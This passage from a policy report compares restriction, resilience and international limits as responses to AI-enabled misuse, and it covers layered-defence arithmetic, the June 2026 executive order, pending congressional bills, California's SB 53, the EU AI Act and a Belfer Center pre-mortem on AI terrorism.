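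One example from Bernardi and colleagues is a small terrorist group that uses AI to attack a power grid. Avoidance includes agreements between police forces to track and prosecute such groups. Defence includes AI tools that find and repair flaws in the grid's software, and networks through which operators warn one another. For remedy, hospitals can have backup power, engineers can rehearse restarting the grid, and a compensation scheme can spread the cost. Bernardi and colleagues use the example only to illustrate the framework, and make no claim about how likely such an attack is or how well these measures would work.

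The boundaries between stages depend on which event counts as the initial harm. If it is the first infection in an epidemic, a vaccine that arrives months later is a remedy, though it works as a defence for each person who receives it in time. Having measures at every stage matters more than how they are labelled. A country that spends its whole budget on screening DNA orders has no money left to limit the harm if an attacker's order gets through.

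### The adaptation cycle

Societies choose these measures in a repeating cycle. They identify and assess the risks, compare possible responses, then put the best ones into practice and measure how well they work. They use the results in the next round. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep this cycle going, which is narrower than the usual meaning.

The first step needs information from every stage of a model's development and use: plans for large training runs, pre-release test results, usage data, and incident reports. Governments have some of this for hacking and much less for biology, where nobody regularly measures how far open models are behind closed ones. The third step gets even less attention. For instance, few governments publish how often DNA suppliers miss a dangerous order, so they cannot easily tell whether spending more on screening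 would be worthwhile.

Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why a society may fail to act on a danger that some of its members understand: others may not understand it, the responsible institutions may lack money or skill, and countries may fail to coordinate. Societies took decades to act on the harm from smoking. AI allows much less time. If one round of the cycle takes two years and open models catch up within seven months, each response will address abilities that have already spread.

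Bernardi and colleagues' case for adaptation resembles Toner's argument about falling costs. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. Bernardi and colleagues still want adaptation to complement controls on AI rather than replace them. Their recommendations include releasing models in stages to give everyone else more time to adapt.

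### Are extraordinary restrictions justified?

Kapoor and Narayanan put more weight on resilience. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that it can reduce the danger of misuse without "extraordinary" government intervention. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it responds to expected harm rather than harm that has occurred, restricts people who are not directly responsible for that harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

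The June directive that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 had all three features of restriction. The Commerce Department acted on feared misuse, the burden fell on Anthropic and its customers, and the order came in a letter from a cabinet secretary. But a law requiring every DNA supplier to screen its orders would have two of these features, since nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA and the suppliers would not be the attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan support better screening, so their test doesn't separate resilience from restriction very clearly. It may be more useful to ask how much legitimate activity a measure prevents. Screening slightly raises the price of an order, whereas a ban on publishing weights removes a product altogether.

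Kapoor and Narayanan's main argument against extraordinary measures is that these measures tend to grow. Even with uranium as a bottleneck, nuclear non-proliferation took a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. AI has no such bottleneck, so a government determined to keep a capability from spreading would have to license new models, restrict open weights and perhaps limit who can use closed models. They ask supporters of restriction where they would stop, and whether they would, for example, restrict the movement of researchers between countries. Other digital technologies with dangerous uses will follow AI, so governments might never give these powers up.

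Kapoor and Narayanan point to earlier cases in which the first reaction went too far. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to spread bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that there are also opposite cases. Terrorists' use of dynamite led to more FBI surveillance, which Americans accepted.

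Their essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) calls their earlier work on AI as a "normal" technology some of the best and wisest writing on the subject. He agrees that this view fits much of the evidence so far, including average economic growth and low unemployment. A normal technology can still do harm. Thompson notes that new technologies usually go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up, and often start an arms race between attack and defence.

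Thompson then asks what would follow if the comparison were wrong. AI that can write its own code might build a better model, which would then build a better one. He cites Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% chance that AI will reach this point by 2028. He observes that cars also changed the world, but never turned themselves into fighter jets or coronaviruses. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson concludes that AI is abnormal because it can gain dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect, and that this justifies stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. They object that he does not specify which restrictions he wants.

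Thompson's point about unexpected abilities is a good argument against relying on defences designed for one threat. A government can't stockpile a vaccine for a virus that nobody has imagined. But the same point weakens the case for restriction, because officials have to know what to test for before they can decide which models to hold back. General measures, such as offline backups, clean air in buildings and a short delay before every major release, are least affected by surprises.

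If AI begins to improve itself quickly, open models might stay only a few months behind the frontier, but those months would contain far more progress. Defenders with early access would have a larger advantage in any work that AI can do alone, while hospitals and vaccine factories would be no faster than before. Brief restrictions would therefore become more valuable, and work on slow defences would have to start even sooner.

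The two sides disagree less about practical measures than about principles. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing before release a mild intervention that could give defenders time, and they call chip export controls modest. But they oppose making restriction the main defence, because one technical breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it. Resilience spreads defensive work across many organisations, so no single breakthrough defeats all of it.

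Governments neglect resilience because it needs laws, budgets and cooperation among many agencies, at which the American government has a poor record, while a president can restrict a company quickly and alone. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that restrictions are also morally satisfying, because they mostly burden the companies that create the risk. This explanation fits the events of 2026, when the Commerce Department needed only a letter to take Fable 5 offline and the June order on cybersecurity provided no new money for hospitals. But it also weakens their recommendation to depend on resilience, because a government that is bad at building resilience may follow that advice and end up with neither resilience nor restrictions.

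### How layers combine

Several imperfect measures together can stop far more attacks than any one of them alone. As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker has to get past three measures that each stop 80% of attempts and fail independently. The share of attempts that succeed is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

Real layers can fail together. An AI agent might help an attacker with every stage, or a budget cut might weaken several agencies at once. If there is also a 10% chance that all three layers fail together, the share that gets through is

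0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.107,

or 10.7%, about 13 times as many. Adding a fourth layer exposed to the same common failure would only bring this down to 10.1%. Halving the chance of a common failure would bring it down to 5.8%. Once a country has a few layers, it may therefore gain more by making them depend on different people, suppliers and budgets than by adding another.

Layers can also seem independent when they are not, because attackers differ in skill. Suppose 90% of attackers are amateurs, whom each layer stops 85% of the time, and 10% are experts, whom each layer stops 35% of the time. Each layer alone still stops 80% of attempts, but about 3% now get past all three, nearly four times as many as in the first example. About nine out of ten successful attackers are experts, and only about one amateur in 300 succeeds.

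This is reassuring only as long as non-experts lack expert skills. If AI made the amateurs in this example as capable as the experts, more than a quarter of all attempts would succeed, even with every layer intact. A 2025 test of one defence against novices could therefore greatly overstate how well a whole system would work against novices using a newer model.

The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. If 100 people a year try and 0.8% succeed, there is slightly less than one success a year. If AI makes the attack seem so easy that 1,000 people try, there are eight, and a new layer that stops 90% of attempts would only bring successes back to the original level. Measures that discourage people from trying, such as a reputation for catching them, can therefore help as much as another technical barrier. Remedies can be compared in the same way, because expected damage is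 the number of attempts times the share that succeed times the damage from each success. A backup system that halves the damage from each success reduces expected damage as much as a layer that halves the success rate.

### Four mixes

Most serious proposals come close to one of four mixes. They differ in what they need, who pays and how they fail.

| Mix | What it needs | Who pays | How fast it acts | Effect on liberty and research | When it fails |
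|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term restriction | Licences for strong models, limits on open weights, checks on ever smaller developers | Developers, users who lose access, taxpayers | Within days for closed models, never for copies already public | Large, and grows as training gets cheaper | One capable developer outside the rules publishes its weights |
| Brief restriction and rapid defence | Tests before release, early access for defenders, staff to install fixes | Developers through delayed sales; taxpayers and operators for the defences | Weeks for the restriction, days to years for the defences | Moderate, if the restriction really ends | Defences take longer than the head start |
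| Resilience with little restriction | Steady funding, duties for DNA suppliers and software makers | Mostly taxpayers, operators and suppliers | Days for updates and air filters, years for factories and buildings | Small for AI research, with some monitoring of purchases and networks | A dangerous ability arrives first, or the money runs out |
| Internationally agreed limits | Agreement among the main AI powers, and ways to check it | All participating countries, through slower progress and inspections | Years | Large, but more evenly shared | A major power cheats or stays out |

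The table understates how quickly long-term restriction can work. When only a few closed models have an ability, restriction can take effect almost at once, sooner than anyone could improve hospitals. It suits a danger so great that even a few extra months are worth a large sacrifice. But after a single open release, a country that had relied on restriction would face the danger with whatever other defences it had. The rules would also continue to hinder researchers after the benefit had gone, unless somebody noticed and lifted them.

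The second mix, which resembles Toner's adaptation buffer, fits cybersecurity best, because a head start of a few months is useful to companies that repair their own software. In biology, a few months is long enough to buy respirators and air filters but not to build a vaccine factory. The mix would work better there if governments started on the slow defences years ahead and kept the restriction for the final months. The mix also depends on somebody ending the restriction on time, and agencies and companies that benefit from controlling access may find reasons to continue it.

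Resilience with little restriction does the most good if fears about AI turn out to be exaggerated, because better hospitals and safer software also help against natural epidemics and ordinary crime. It does the least good if the fears are justified and the danger is close. It still places some burdens on liberty, since wastewater testing, records of DNA purchases and network monitoring all collect information about people who have done nothing wrong. Its main practical weakness is unsteady funding.

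International limits would stop developers abroad from carrying on, which is what defeats national restrictions. They would also spread the burden, so no country would have to fall behind its rivals to be safe. The American and Chinese talks are far from any such limits, but governments could begin the preparations that Barnett recommends without committing themselves. An agreement that came into force in five years would not stop non-experts from misusing abilities that are already public, though it might slow the arrival of new ones.

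The first mix makes AI developers carry more of the cost, and the third leaves most of it with the people who might be attacked. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests a way to estimate that cost. The federal government has required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks for years, and Carpenter wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. To use invented numbers, if an attack costing $100 billion had a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year, the expected loss would be $200 million a year, and a programme that halved the chance would be worth up to $100 million a year. Nobody knows the true probability, so such figures could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. But governments already make such judgements without writing them down, and a published estimate would at least show their assumptions. It could also be the basis for a levy on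 developers to pay for public defences.

Political support matters as well. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* explains Sebastian Mallaby's trilemma as the need to encourage innovation, prevent a national security catastrophe and reassure an anxious public. Long-term restriction hinders innovation. Resilience hinders it less but may not reassure people, since a government that repairs water systems while stronger models keep coming out can seem to be ignoring the cause. The second mix partly addresses all three needs, which may explain why American policy has moved towards it.

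### Where current law fits

The executive order of 2 June 2026 is the clearest example of brief restriction. It directs agencies to create a classified test of hacking ability, and the head of the National Security Agency decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

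These provisions are voluntary, and nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models, according to the text in the Federal Register. The administration also shortened the period from the 90 days requested in an earlier draft, as reported in Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order defines a covered model only by its hacking ability, so a model could be dangerous in biology without qualifying. Separate agreements partly fill this gap. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that CAISI tests models before release, including for biological and chemical risks, under voluntary agreements with major developers.

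It is less clear how free developers are to refuse. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as "voluntary in form" but notes how much machinery it creates. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce sent Anthropic the directive on Fable 5, and other developers may have concluded that cooperation was wise. If companies volunteer because they fear an improvised directive, the system has some of the drawbacks of licensing but lacks its published criteria and right of appeal.

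Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made further promises in an accord they signed with the White House in September. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the deadlines they accepted in December. By the end of the year, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By the end of January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

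Campaigners want the government to set the standards instead. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding federal rules and compulsory independent audits. They also wanted states to remain free to go further than Congress.

All three recent proposals in Congress leave stronger state laws in place. They would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have somebody evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain how they differ. The following table sets them beside the rules that already exist:

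| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests the model | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2 June 2026 | In force, voluntary for developers | Government, for up to 30 days | None |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposal | Independent organisations | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal | Independent organisations | Yes, because release requires approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government staff inside the companies | Yes |
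| California's SB 53 | In force | The developer | None |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act binding, code voluntary | The developer, often with outside evaluators | The European Commission can require withdrawal from the EU market |

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version had a Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, and aimed to avoid a patchwork of state rules, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill. The July version matched each developer's duties to its size, which would mean fewer duties for small companies but could miss one with a dangerous model.

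The MONITOR Act would require a licence to release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the change would be smaller than it sounds, and developers might benefit from having rules they can read in advance.

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of these proposals and the only one with support from both parties. Models would have to meet government standards. The regulator could also limit how quickly a company's models gain abilities and require meaningful human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would cover an AI agent that accidentally breaks into a network, but it is less clear whether it would cover deliberate misuse by a customer, which is the case that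 matters for non-experts.

The draft's biggest problem is how slowly it would take effect. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, more than two and a half times the longest lag between open and closed models that AISI measured in July. Like the bills on DNA screening, all three proposals will have to start again in the new Congress if they do not pass by early January.

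California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires much less. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and report on those risks when they release a new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who raise concerns, and a violation can cost a developer up to $1 million. It doesn't let the state block a model's release. It mainly supports the first step of Bernardi and colleagues' adaptation cycle, because it gives officials information that developers would otherwise share only voluntarily.

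The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act exempts open models from some other duties, but these still apply to open models that pose systemic risks. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin fining developers in August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules give the EU influence over foreign developers, but only those that want European customers.

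The Californian and European rules therefore mostly produce information and require developers to manage their own risks. The June order comes closer to the second mix because it combines early access with help for defenders, but it lacks the money needed for a rapid defence. MONITOR and SAFE AI could support either brief or long-term restriction, depending on what a developer would have to show before release and whether the restriction expires. All three congressional proposals concentrate on developers, so even if one passes, the respirators and hospital technicians will still need funding.

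### What a first major attack would show

After a serious attack, governments would be under pressure to change the mix at once, probably before investigators knew what had gone wrong. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published at Harvard in October 2026, tries to prepare for that moment. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a failure has already happened and work back to its causes. The paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack, and ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

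Stephen Casper, one of its four authors, described the reasoning to Pazzanese (2026) in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. He expects a major event to involve either a closed model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model. A major event here means a terrorist incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds that some frontier AI laws use.

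This prediction would be easy to confirm, because those two categories include most of the models that a non-expert could use. After an attack with a closed model, people would also be tempted to call its safeguards poor simply because they had failed. A fair test would require someone to rate each developer's safeguards before any attack. If an attacker then succeeded with help from a closed model that independent testers had recently judged well protected, the prediction would clearly fail, and every mix that relies on safeguards would look weaker.

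The two outcomes that Casper expects would support different reforms. If a developer had released a closed model with weak safeguards, or ignored warnings about a customer, the case for binding standards and compulsory audits would be much stronger. If the attacker had used an open-weight model, investigators would need to establish whether anyone tested it before publication and what happened to the results. A government that saw a warning and did nothing would have failed differently from one that had no power to ask for the results.

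If an attack succeeded partly because a DNA supplier skipped its checks or a utility left a known flaw unrepaired for a year, that would be evidence for spending more on resilience, even if the AI had been essential to the attack. Investigators should also ask whether the attacker could have done the same with a search engine. If so, the attack would provide little evidence about restrictions on AI, however often the attacker had used a chatbot.

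A lack of attacks is harder to learn from. If major attacks happened on average once every five years, there would still be a 45% chance of going four years without one. Governments would learn more from smaller events, including plots police stopped, dangerous orders suppliers refused, and attacks well below Casper's threshold. These are also the events an amateur is most likely to cause.
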